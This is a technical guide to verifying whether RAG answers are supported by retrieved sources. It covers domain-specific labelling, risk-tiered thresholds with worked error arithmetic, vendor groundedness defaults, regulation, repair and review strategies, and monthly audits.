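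Recalculation can confirm a number even when the answer describes adjusted profit as reported profit or uses a figure that the company later restated. It also can't check an explanation such as "revenue rose because of higher prices", which needs a text verifier and a passage that gives the cause. The answer should therefore go through both checks, with the calculated claims marked so that the text verifier doesn't reject them for being absent from the filing.

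Financial answers also tend to contain many figures, any of which could be wrong. That is why most of the longest responses in *AgenticFinBench* contained a hallucinated or unverified claim, even though such claims were rare overall.

### Why one label scheme cannot serve all three fields

In all three fields, whether a source supports a claim can depend on details the claim doesn't state. An appeal deadline depends on the opposing party, a dose on the patient, and a growth rate on the company and period. The annotator and the verifier both need these details along with the claim and the passage. Each label then applies to a particular user or request, so it may be wrong for the next.

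The fields differ in which inferences and approximations they can accept. The rules below are one reasonable starting point.

| Question for the annotator | Law | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which details must match? | Jurisdiction, court, date, parties, stage of the case | Patient group, other illnesses, route, timing | Company or segment, period, currency, unit |
| Which inferences count as support? | A stated step through a definition or exception | A dose calculated from the guideline's formula | Any correct calculation from the right figures |
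| What if sources conflict? | Rank them by authority; if that fails, "unsettled" | Use the current guideline for that patient, or refer to a clinician | Use the latest restated figure and say so |
| How much rounding is acceptable? | None for deadlines | None that crosses a safety limit | As much as the stated precision implies |

Some labels are essential in one field but have little use in another. A question of law can be unsettled even when the search has found every relevant authority, whereas a company's revenue growth has a definite value once the figures and periods are fixed. Under the TRIVIA+ guideline, annotators choose "contradicted" when two labels fit equally well. Annotators who follow this rule on a disputed point of law could mark a careful account of both positions as an error.

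A single "inferred" label would cover both a lawyer's reading of an exception and a growth rate calculated from two table cells. These need separate labels because a program can check the growth rate, but only a legally trained reviewer can judge the reading of the exception. Medical labels also need to record severity, because "not mentioned" could describe either a harmless remark or an invented dose.

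A company that works in several fields can use "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned" as common labels and add details for each field. Legal records would also include jurisdiction, date and status, medical records the patient group and the severity of an error, and financial records the cells and the formula. A claim that relies on an out-of-scope authority or a figure from the wrong period should count as unsupported, even when the passage contains the claim's exact words. If one team follows that rule and another doesn't, both can report a residual error of 1 percent while their systems make very different numbers of harmful mistakes.

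## Setting thresholds for four levels of risk

Once a team has defined what counts as support in its field, it has to decide how many unsupported claims to tolerate. That depends on how people use the answers, so two systems with the same verifier and documents can need very different thresholds.

### From a description of the use to a threshold

The following procedure gives a claim threshold and an answer rule for one use:

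1. Describe the use and its user: who asks, what they are likely to do with the answer, and whether they can check it first.
2. List the harms of a miss and of a false alarm, including what users do when they get no answer.
3. Set a limit on residual error.
4. Choose the answer rule.
5. On labelled claims from that use, find the loosest claim threshold whose 95 percent upper bound on residual error is within the limit.
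6. Confirm the threshold on fresh labelled claims.

Setting the limit is the hardest part. One way is to work backwards from the amount of harm the team would accept:

limit = H / (N × h)

Here H is the number of harmful errors the team would accept a month, N is the number of claims it shows a month, and h is the chance that an unsupported claim leads to harm once a user reads it. Suppose the pharmacy's help page shows 20,000 claims about doses a month, and one unsupported dose claim in 100 leads to harm. To keep harm to one case a month, the limit has to be 1 / (20,000 × 0.01), or 0.5 percent. A limit of 1.5 percent would allow three cases.

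Nobody knows h precisely, but colleagues can dispute a written guess more easily than an unexplained "95 percent". The team should also set the limit before it sees the verifier's results, or it will be tempted to choose a limit the verifier can meet.

### Four uses on the same labelled claims

The table applies the first, second and fourth steps to four invented uses.

| Use | Harm of a miss | Harm of a false alarm | Answer rule |
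|---|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation about films | The user repeats a wrong fact | The answer is duller | Show the accepted claims if they are at least 75 percent of the answer |
| Finance: questions about company filings | An investor relies on a wrong figure | An analyst has to look the figure up | Every figure accepted |
| Medicine: patients' questions about their tablets | A patient takes a wrong dose | A patient waits for advice, or guesses | Every dose and warning accepted |
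| Law: tenants' questions about eviction | A tenant misses a deadline | A tenant pays for advice, or goes without | Every claim about a right, deadline or procedure accepted |

Suppose the teams set limits of 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 percent, and their verifiers all perform as in the 1,000-claim sample used earlier.

| Use | Limit | Loosest threshold that qualifies | Residual error | Upper bound | Supported claims kept |
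|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 6% | 0.50 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 96% |
| Finance | 3% | 0.80 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 87% |
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.95 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 66% |
| Law | 0.5% | None | – | – | – |

Both the limits and their order are assumptions. A team could reasonably be stricter about a dose, because a wrong one can do permanent harm within hours, than about a legal point that a lawyer will read before anyone acts on it. The four uses share one sample only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. In practice, each use needs its own labeled claims, because the same threshold lets through more errors when more claims are unsupported to begin with.

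The medical result is fragile, because one more miss among the 600 accepted claims would have pushed the upper bound just above 1.5 percent. The team also used the same labels to choose the threshold and to test it, so it needs a fresh sample. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, a new sample of 600 accepted claims has only about a 65 percent chance of passing, because the test allows at most three misses. With 610 claims, the test allows four, and the chance rises to about 80 percent.

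For law, more labels will help only if some of the highest-scoring claims are more reliable than the rest. Suppose that claims scoring above 0.99 have a true error rate of 0.1 percent. A sample of 1,260 of them, with up to two misses allowed, would confirm the 0.5 percent limit about 87 percent of the time. If the error rate stays at 0.5 percent even for the highest-scoring claims, more labelling won't produce a threshold that reliably passes, and the team needs a better verifier or human review. A reviewer who caught two thirds of the misses would lower the bound from 1.3 percent to about 0.4 percent, but the team would have to measure the reviewer's catch rate too.

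A limit on the error rate among claims permits a higher error rate among answers. If errors are independent and each use is exactly at its limit, an answer with five accepted claims contains at least one unsupported claim 27 percent of the time in casual use, 14 percent in finance and 7 percent in medicine.

False alarms cause good answers to be withheld. At a threshold of 0.95, a rule that required all five claims in an answer to pass would show only about 13 percent of fully supported answers. The medical rule above checks only doses and warnings. It would show 44 percent of fully supported answers with two such claims, still withholding most of them. By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.95 on this sample makes sense only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a blocked claim. A team that doesn't think misses are that much worse should reconsider its limit.

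### Consequences differ within a field

A team should assign risk tiers by the consequence of an error as well as by field. For example, a clinic's assistant may tell a patient that the clinic opens at nine on Saturday and that the limit is six tablets a day. Both claims belong to medicine, but a wrong opening time wastes a trip, while a wrong tablet limit could cause an overdose. Applying the medical threshold to both would block about a third of the correct opening times for very little benefit. The field still matters because it determines the labelling rules and who is qualified to label.

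Sorting by field alone can also be too lenient. An airline's refund deadline is a customer service matter, but a wrong answer about it can cost a customer the price of a ticket. In one of LatticeFlow AI's examples, the airline's document allows 90 days but the model's answer gives 30, so a customer could give up a valid claim. LatticeFlow AI's test selects questions by the consequences of a wrong answer.

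The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, applies a similar principle to AI in general. Its framework for bank examiners suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, the power to act that the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). A simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework also considers whether a decision is reversible and how it affects customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Reversibility is a useful test for claims as well, since an investor can often correct a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, while a tenant who misses a deadline may be unable to get it extended.

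A claim's wording is a poor guide to how serious an error in it would be. "The office closes at five" is trivial if it refers to a law firm's reception, but critical if it refers to the court counter where a tenant has to file a defence that day. The person or program assigning the tier therefore needs the question and the surrounding answer as well as the claim.

### Routing a mixed answer

An answer can contain claims from several tiers, so the system should split the answer into claims, assign each claim to a tier, apply that tier's threshold, and then apply the answer rule. Choosing a tier from the question alone is risky because a model may give a dose when the patient asked only about opening hours. Claims that depend on each other should share the strictest tier among them. For example, if an answer gives a dose and then says that it applies to adults, the age condition needs the same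 threshold as the dose.

Suppose a fully supported answer contains one claim about a dose and four about the clinic's hours and location, and every claim must pass for the system to show the answer. The system shows it about 55 percent of the time if it applies the medical threshold to the dose and the casual threshold to the rest, but only 13 percent of the time if it applies the medical threshold to all five claims.

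Routing introduces errors of its own. For every 1,000 dose claims that the system wrongly sends to the casual threshold, it accepts 40 unsupported claims instead of 3. For every 1,000 claims about opening hours that it wrongly sends to the medical threshold, it blocks 263 more supported claims and prevents 37 misses. If a miss about a dose is 99 times as bad as a blocked claim, and a miss about opening hours is only as bad as a blocked claim, the first mistake costs 3,400 units and the second costs 226. The system should therefore choose the stricter tier whenever the probability that a claim belongs there exceeds:

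226 / (226 + 3,400) ≈ 6%

Errors from misrouting also count toward the limit on residual error. If the system sends 10 percent of dose claims to the casual threshold, the residual error for doses rises from 0.5 to about 1.1 percent. At 20 percent it reaches 1.6 percent, which is over the medical limit even though both thresholds are working as intended. A team should have people assign the correct tier to each claim in the test set, then run the whole system on it, including the routing, because testing each threshold separately would miss these errors.

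### Product defaults

Several cloud providers sell groundedness checks with a default or suggested threshold. In Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, a language model grades a whole response from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and the default pass mark is 3. The documentation gives no error rate for responses that score 3. Microsoft also offers a stricter check, Groundedness Pro, which returns only true or false.

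Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has no default threshold. Its programming interface requires the developer to set one, according to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig*. Bedrock scores a whole response and can block it if the score is below the threshold, which can range from 0 to 0.99. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* calls 0.7 "a reasonable starting point" for conversational and reasoning uses, but only on the Standard version of the check. The Classic version lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences.

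The Classic and Standard versions can score the same response differently, so AWS advises customers who switch to test their thresholds on their own data. A developer can also switch by accident, because Bedrock resets a Standard configuration to Classic if an update doesn't name the version. The threshold chosen for Standard scores then applies to Classic scores.

In Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the default threshold of 0.6 is the confidence the system needs before it cites a passage in support of a claim. The system treats each sentence as one claim and counts a sentence with any wrong detail as ungrounded. It separately gives the whole answer a support score, which is a rough estimate of the share of claims that are grounded. In one example, a two-sentence answer that correctly names the director of *Titanic* but then wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast scores 0.54. A single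 error would lower the score less in a longer answer, but developers can also request a score for each claim.

A 3 from Microsoft, a 0.7 from Amazon and a 0.6 from Google therefore measure different things, and none corresponds to a known residual error. They are starting points for a test on labelled data.

### Rules of thumb for legal and medical uses

No published error rates seem to support the common advice to use 0.95 for legal and medical answers. If 0.95 is a claim threshold, its effect depends on the verifier. If it is the share of claims that must pass, it would let through the 25-claim answer with a tenfold overdose.

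The thresholds that vendors publish are lower and no better supported. Openlayer's *RAG Groundedness Evaluation Guide (Feb 2026)* recommends scores above 0.85 for critical fields such as law and healthcare, and suggests that 0.75 may be acceptable for customer support. Openlayer sells software for testing AI systems, and the guide gives no labelled data or error rates for either number. Its score is the share of claims that are supported, so a long answer can pass despite a serious error. The guide also puts agreement between judge models and human evaluators at 80 percent, so judge errors could move a score by more than the ten-point gap between the two thresholds.

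AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* suggests that a customer-facing application in finance "may need a high threshold", and its demonstration uses 0.85. LatticeFlow AI calls a score of 0.9 "highly faithful" even in its test of critical information, where the one claim in ten that is wrong could be the refund deadline. Uses with lower tolerance for error do need stricter settings, as these vendors say, but a developer can't infer from their numbers how many errors will remain.

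### What regulators require

None of the main frameworks sets a numerical threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems, and set their own tolerance for each risk.

The EU's AI Act is binding and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum. These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for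 stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The transparency duties in Article 50, which include telling people they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT.

The Act's classes depend on a system's purpose as well as its field. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone high-risk uses and medical devices among the regulated products. A tool that helps a judge research the law is also high-risk. But a system that answers an analyst's questions about company filings is probably not, and a pharmacy page that only explains leaflets may not be either. A team can't use the legal class as its risk tier, because a page outside the high-risk group can still give a patient the wrong dose.

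US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends more rigorous oversight for models with greater materiality, which depends on a model's purpose and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. Banks set their own performance thresholds, and the guidance creates no enforceable standards. It excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so it doesn't cover RAG systems that write answers. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. The agencies also announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

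The OCC framework for examiners, issued in November 2026, covers generative AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order. Under its main principle, a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. Morrison Foerster's summary adds that banks may set monitoring thresholds in the same way, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework includes illustrative risk tiers but creates no enforceable requirements.

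State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank that follows the six-step procedure would have evidence to show an examiner, but it would have to defend the limit as its own choice.

### Stating the tier in the prompt

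It would be simpler to tell the answering model how much risk is acceptable and let it decide when to refuse. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to do this. The prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold t, which varied at random between 0 and 1 during training. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned 0, and a wrong answer lost t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is:

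p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, which matches the cost rule. A model that learned the rule perfectly would become more cautious whenever the prompt stated a higher threshold.

The model did not learn to adjust to the threshold t given in the prompt. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its rates of refusal and error hardly changed with t. It refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at t = 1. The ratio of correct to wrong answers did not rise with t. Wu and colleagues suggest that varying t at random made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

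This preliminary experiment used a model with 4 billion parameters, which answered from its own reasoning instead of retrieved documents. A larger model might do better. But the result shows that a model can be given an explicit threshold, trained on rewards that match it, and still behave much the same at every level of risk. A developer who writes "this is a medical question, so be very careful" in a prompt has even less reason to expect a particular error rate.

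Wu and colleagues had more success when they moved the threshold outside the model. The model outputs a confidence p with each answer, and a separate rule withholds the answer if p is below the threshold t. One version of the training reward is 2py − p², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of a correct answer is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p = q, so the reward trains the model to report its true chance of being correct. The developer can set a different t for each risk tier without retraining the model.

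Wu and colleagues measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much selective refusal improved the ratio of correct to wrong answers on a harder set of mathematics problems. Their best result was 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. When the small model flagged individual claims instead of refusing whole answers, the gain was smaller, at 0.183, but still well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.019. The stated confidence estimates whether an answer is correct, not whether the retrieved text supports it, so a RAG system still needs a verifier.

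The same design suits the verifier, which scores every claim in the same way while ordinary code applies the threshold for the tier. A stricter prompt for legal or medical claims can change the verifier's verdicts, but the size of the change varies widely between models, as it did in Verma's test of legal citations. A team that uses a different prompt for each tier should treat each prompt as a separate verifier, with its own labelled claims and threshold.

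## Handling failed answers and resetting the threshold

A claim threshold identifies claims that a system should not show unchanged. The developer still has to decide what to do with them, and every option can introduce new errors.

| Response | New error it can introduce | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | A condition disappears, and a true sentence misleads | Almost none |
| Rewrite it from the retrieved context | A correct claim becomes wrong, or the model invents a new detail | Another model call and a second check |
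| Search again | The new passages are outdated or off the point | A search, a new answer and a new check |
| Show a warning | Users ignore it, or distrust sound claims too | None for the system, but the user has to check |
| Decline to answer | The user guesses or turns to a worse source | None, but the user still has no answer |
| Send it to a person | The reviewer approves the error | The review itself and the wait for it |

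### Deleting and rewriting

Suppose a leaflet limits adults to six tablets a day, and adults under 50 kg to four. The answer gives both limits, but the verifier scores the second at 0.60 because the leaflet puts it in a table. With a threshold of 0.7, the system deletes the four-tablet limit. The remaining claim matches the leaflet but could harm a user who weighs 45 kg. The test for missing context in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* also works for deletions. If restoring the deleted text would change the verdict on a remaining claim, the system should not show that claim alone.

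In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three repairs on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. Each repair applied to claims with a verifier score below 0.50. When a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system eventually deleted the claim. The last column gives the verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B, one of three judge models.

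| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in this order, but the levels are unreliable because the judges also found unsupported content in 74 to 98 percent of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Kept content isn't necessarily useful, either. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu.

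The repairs also changed 83.5 percent of the clean answers. Of the rejected claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to human annotations, only 40 percent were unsupported.

Rewriting a correct claim can make it wrong, as Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) found in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, GPT-4.1 mini acted as the verifier by checking each claim against European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims up to three times. Across 12 runs per question, the verifier rejected 606 claims, of which 284 contradicted the guidelines and 235 were consistent with them. Counting repeated claims once, the verifier wrongly rejected 75 claims, and 15 of those ended up wrong. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still rejected in the final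 answers.

Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7 percent of final answers, but that figure leaves out errors in claims the verifier accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the estimated error rate was 3.2 percent (95 percent interval 0.7 to 6.7). At that rate, with about seven accepted claims per answer and errors spread at random, roughly one answer in five would contain such an error. A developer should also count corrections and new errors separately, as the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends.

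Repeated attempts give unsupported claims more chances to pass. If a verifier misses 20 percent of unsupported claims and the model writes a new one on each attempt, the chance that at least one passes within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. A second search at least adds evidence, unlike another rewrite from the same passages. But a search worded like the rejected claim may return an old leaflet containing the same mistake.

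### Predicting faithfulness as part of answering

Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, define a task called Answering with Faithfulness. The system returns an answer and a prediction v, which is 1 if it expects the retrieved passages to support the answer and 0 if not. When v is 0, a fallback replaces the answer. Two measures score the answer and the prediction together:

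- Precision = faithful answers with v = 1 / all answers with v = 1
- Recall = faithful answers with v = 1 / questions that the passages can answer

Suppose the passages can answer 80 of 100 questions. The model answers 64 of those faithfully, and the predictor accepts 56 of the faithful answers plus 4 unfaithful ones. Precision is 56/60, or 0.93. Recall is 56/80, or 0.70. It equals the predictor's recall (56/64) times the share of answerable questions the model answers faithfully (64/80), so recall can be low because the predictor rejects faithful answers or because the model produces too few of them.

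The methods differ in when they make the prediction. Some have the answering model reply that it doesn't know. Others check whether the passages are enough to answer the question before the model writes anything, and others check whether the passages support the finished answer. Filice and colleagues tested these methods on about 11,000 questions from three datasets with six models. The table gives F1 scores for versions that use written reasoning and worked examples.

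| Method | Llama 3, 3B | Llama 3, 70B | Qwen 2.5, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 56.7 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Let the model say it doesn't know | 54.7 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| Check the passages before answering | 56.9 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Check the finished answer | 59.0 | 70.8 | 72.5 |

Checking the finished answer worked best with every model, but on the largest one its lead over the refusal prompt ("doesn't know") is too small to mean much. The methods that produce a score had an advantage over that prompt, because they used the threshold that worked best on the test questions. A score is still more useful to a developer with several risk tiers, because a refusal prompt has no threshold to adjust.

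They then tried three fallbacks:

- **Answer from memory, without the passages.** On biomedical questions, only half of which the passages could answer, this raised accuracy by 10.4 percent for Llama 70B but by only 0.1 percent for the smallest Falcon model. It brought little or no gain for most models on the other two datasets, where the passages could answer about 82 percent of questions.
- **Switch to a larger model.** Better faithfulness predictions gave higher accuracy for the same share of questions switched from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion one.
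- **Decline.** With Llama 8B on Natural Questions, the area under the curve of accuracy against share of questions answered was 67.3 using the model's own confidence. It rose to 70.1 with a check of the passages added, and to 74.3 with a check of the answer instead.

Like FRANQ, the first fallback suits casual use but not a service that promises sourced answers. Every question was in English and had one short correct answer found in a single passage, so the results may not apply to long answers that are only partly supported.

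### Warning the user

Of the measures reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), general notices that an AI system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, ChatGPT's standard warning did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors.

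A warning should name the doubtful claim and show the relevant passage, for example "The leaflet does not give an interval between doses." The organisation may still be liable even if it gives such a warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

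Declining to answer avoids these problems but also withholds the supported claims. In the legal pilot described earlier, none of the six blanket refusals counted as a suitable response.

### Whether reviewers catch what a verifier has passed

No study seems to have measured how many unsupported claims professionals catch after a RAG verifier has accepted them. The closest is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 people checked AI answers about science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Each person saw either the full article, three retrieved passages or an AI explanation. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

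| Reviewers saw | Seconds per check | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| An AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% |

Reviewers who saw the explanation missed most of the errors, yet felt as confident as the other reviewers. The explaining model was prompted to justify each answer, right or wrong, so this condition resembles a verifier that accepts a false claim and gives reasons. The reviewers were members of the public and the errors were planted, so experts might do better.

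Expert reviewers can let errors through, though. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct it adequately, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Editing a draft can also take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves, according to a study described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

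Reviewers should read the claim and the passages and decide whether the claim is supported before they see the verifier's verdict or reasons. A team can measure the reviewers' catch rate by planting known unsupported claims in the queue. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted claims, human review removes about 60 percent of the errors that reach it.

### The KPN study

In the University of Amsterdam master's thesis *Scalable Oversight*, Retolaza Ardanaz (2026) tried to build a gate to identify which outputs need review. The test set was 45 summaries of customer calls at KPN, a Dutch telecoms company. In human review, 12 passed, 20 failed and 13 were left undecided, which left only 32 for setting thresholds.

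The study used two factuality metrics. UIEFID measures how much of the information in a summary is consistent with the call. QAFactEval answers the same questions from the summary and from the call, then compares the answers. The aim was to catch at least 80 percent of bad summaries while rejecting at most 25 percent of good ones, but no threshold on either metric met both targets. The backup rule was to choose the threshold with the highest kappa, which was 0.00 for UIEFID and 0.01 for QAFactEval. The UIEFID threshold rejects nothing, while the QAFactEval threshold caught 16 of the 20 bad summaries but rejected 7 of the 12 good ones.

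Retolaza Ardanaz then chose the thresholds again on 300 random resamples of the data. The middle 90 percent of the resulting thresholds ran from 0 to 0.84 for UIEFID and from 0.01 to 4.64 for QAFactEval, so a slightly different set of summaries could have produced a very different threshold.

The final gate sent a summary to review if either score was within 0.02 of its threshold or if only one metric passed. It passed 3 summaries automatically, sent 42 to review and failed none. It could not have failed any on these scores, because every summary meets a UIEFID threshold of zero. The thesis concludes that the gate mainly serves to route cases to review. But the gate saves reviewers very little work when it sends them 93 percent of the cases.

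Agreement between Openlayer's built-in answer-correctness metric and the labels also varied by dataset, with a kappa of 0.29 on the KPN summaries and 1.00 on 100 public cases. Openlayer's faithfulness metric had a kappa of only 0.12 at KPN. The public cases came from just 34 original records, and the two comparisons used different versions of the reference metrics, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study is small and covers summaries rather than answers to questions, but it gives teams good reason to test a vendor's metric against their own labels.

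### Changes that invalidate a threshold

| Change | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Answering model | Thresholds set on GPT-4's claims often failed on claims from small open models |
| Retriever | In the cardiology study, the verifier caught 42 to 47 of 59 confirmed errors, depending on the retrieval set-up |
| Document collection | In the same study, 37 of the 606 rejected claims followed a different version of a guideline |
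| Splitter | Different splits of the same biographies gave average scores from 33 to 62 percent |
| Verifier version | Three scoring libraries needed thresholds of 0.49, 0.67 and 0.75 to pass the same share of good answers |
| User mix | A threshold of 0.50 sent 34 percent of claims to repair in summaries and 50 percent in answers to questions |

The last row comes from Mulakkayala and colleagues, whose verifier gave a median score of 0.97 to claims in summaries but only 0.56 to claims in answers to questions. An assistant that starts getting more questions and fewer summary requests would therefore reject more claims, even if nobody changed the software.

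A team should record the version of every component and regularly run the verifier on a fixed set of labelled claims. If the scores shift, the verifier has changed, possibly because a provider updated it without notice. This test can't detect new kinds of question or new errors by the answering model, so the team also has to audit live answers.

### One month of audit figures

Suppose the pharmacy's limit on residual error is 1.5 percent, and its help page shows 40,000 accepted claims a month. Each month, annotators who can't see the verifier scores label 1,000 of these claims, drawn at random from different answers. The team decides in advance to recalibrate if nine or more are unsupported, because nine is the smallest number that puts the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate above 1.5 percent.

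If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, this rule triggers a needless recalibration in about 7 percent of months, or a little less than once a year. If the true rate reaches 1.5 percent, the rule has about a 96 percent chance of detecting it in a single month. An audit of 600 claims would cause a needless recalibration in about a third of months.

In this made-up month, the pharmacy replaced its leaflets on the 22nd. The upper end of each 90 percent interval is the same 95 percent upper bound.

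| Period | Claims audited | Unsupported | Residual error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–21, old leaflets | 700 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.1–0.9% |
| Days 22–30, new leaflets | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 0.7–3.5% |
| Whole month | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.3–1.3% |

The monthly total is below the trigger and implies that users saw about 280 unsupported claims. But if the error rate had stayed constant, there would have been only about a 3 percent chance of at least five of the seven errors falling in the last nine days. The comparison is fair because the month is split at the date of the leaflet change, regardless of when the errors occurred. The team can no longer show that its limit holds, so it should send dose claims to a pharmacist until it has enough labels from the new leaflets to reset the threshold.

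At the speeds that Irons and colleagues measured with passages or full articles, 1,000 checks would take 9 to 13 hours, and longer documents would take more. A second verifier can help find errors faster. In the cardiology study, 3 of the 11 accepted claims that a second model disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. A team that oversamples disputed claims has to weight the results as described earlier. Without weighting, Masimov and colleagues would have put the error rate at 5 percent instead of 3.2 percent. The team should also label some rejected claims each month, because an audit of accepted claims cannot detect a rise in false alarms.
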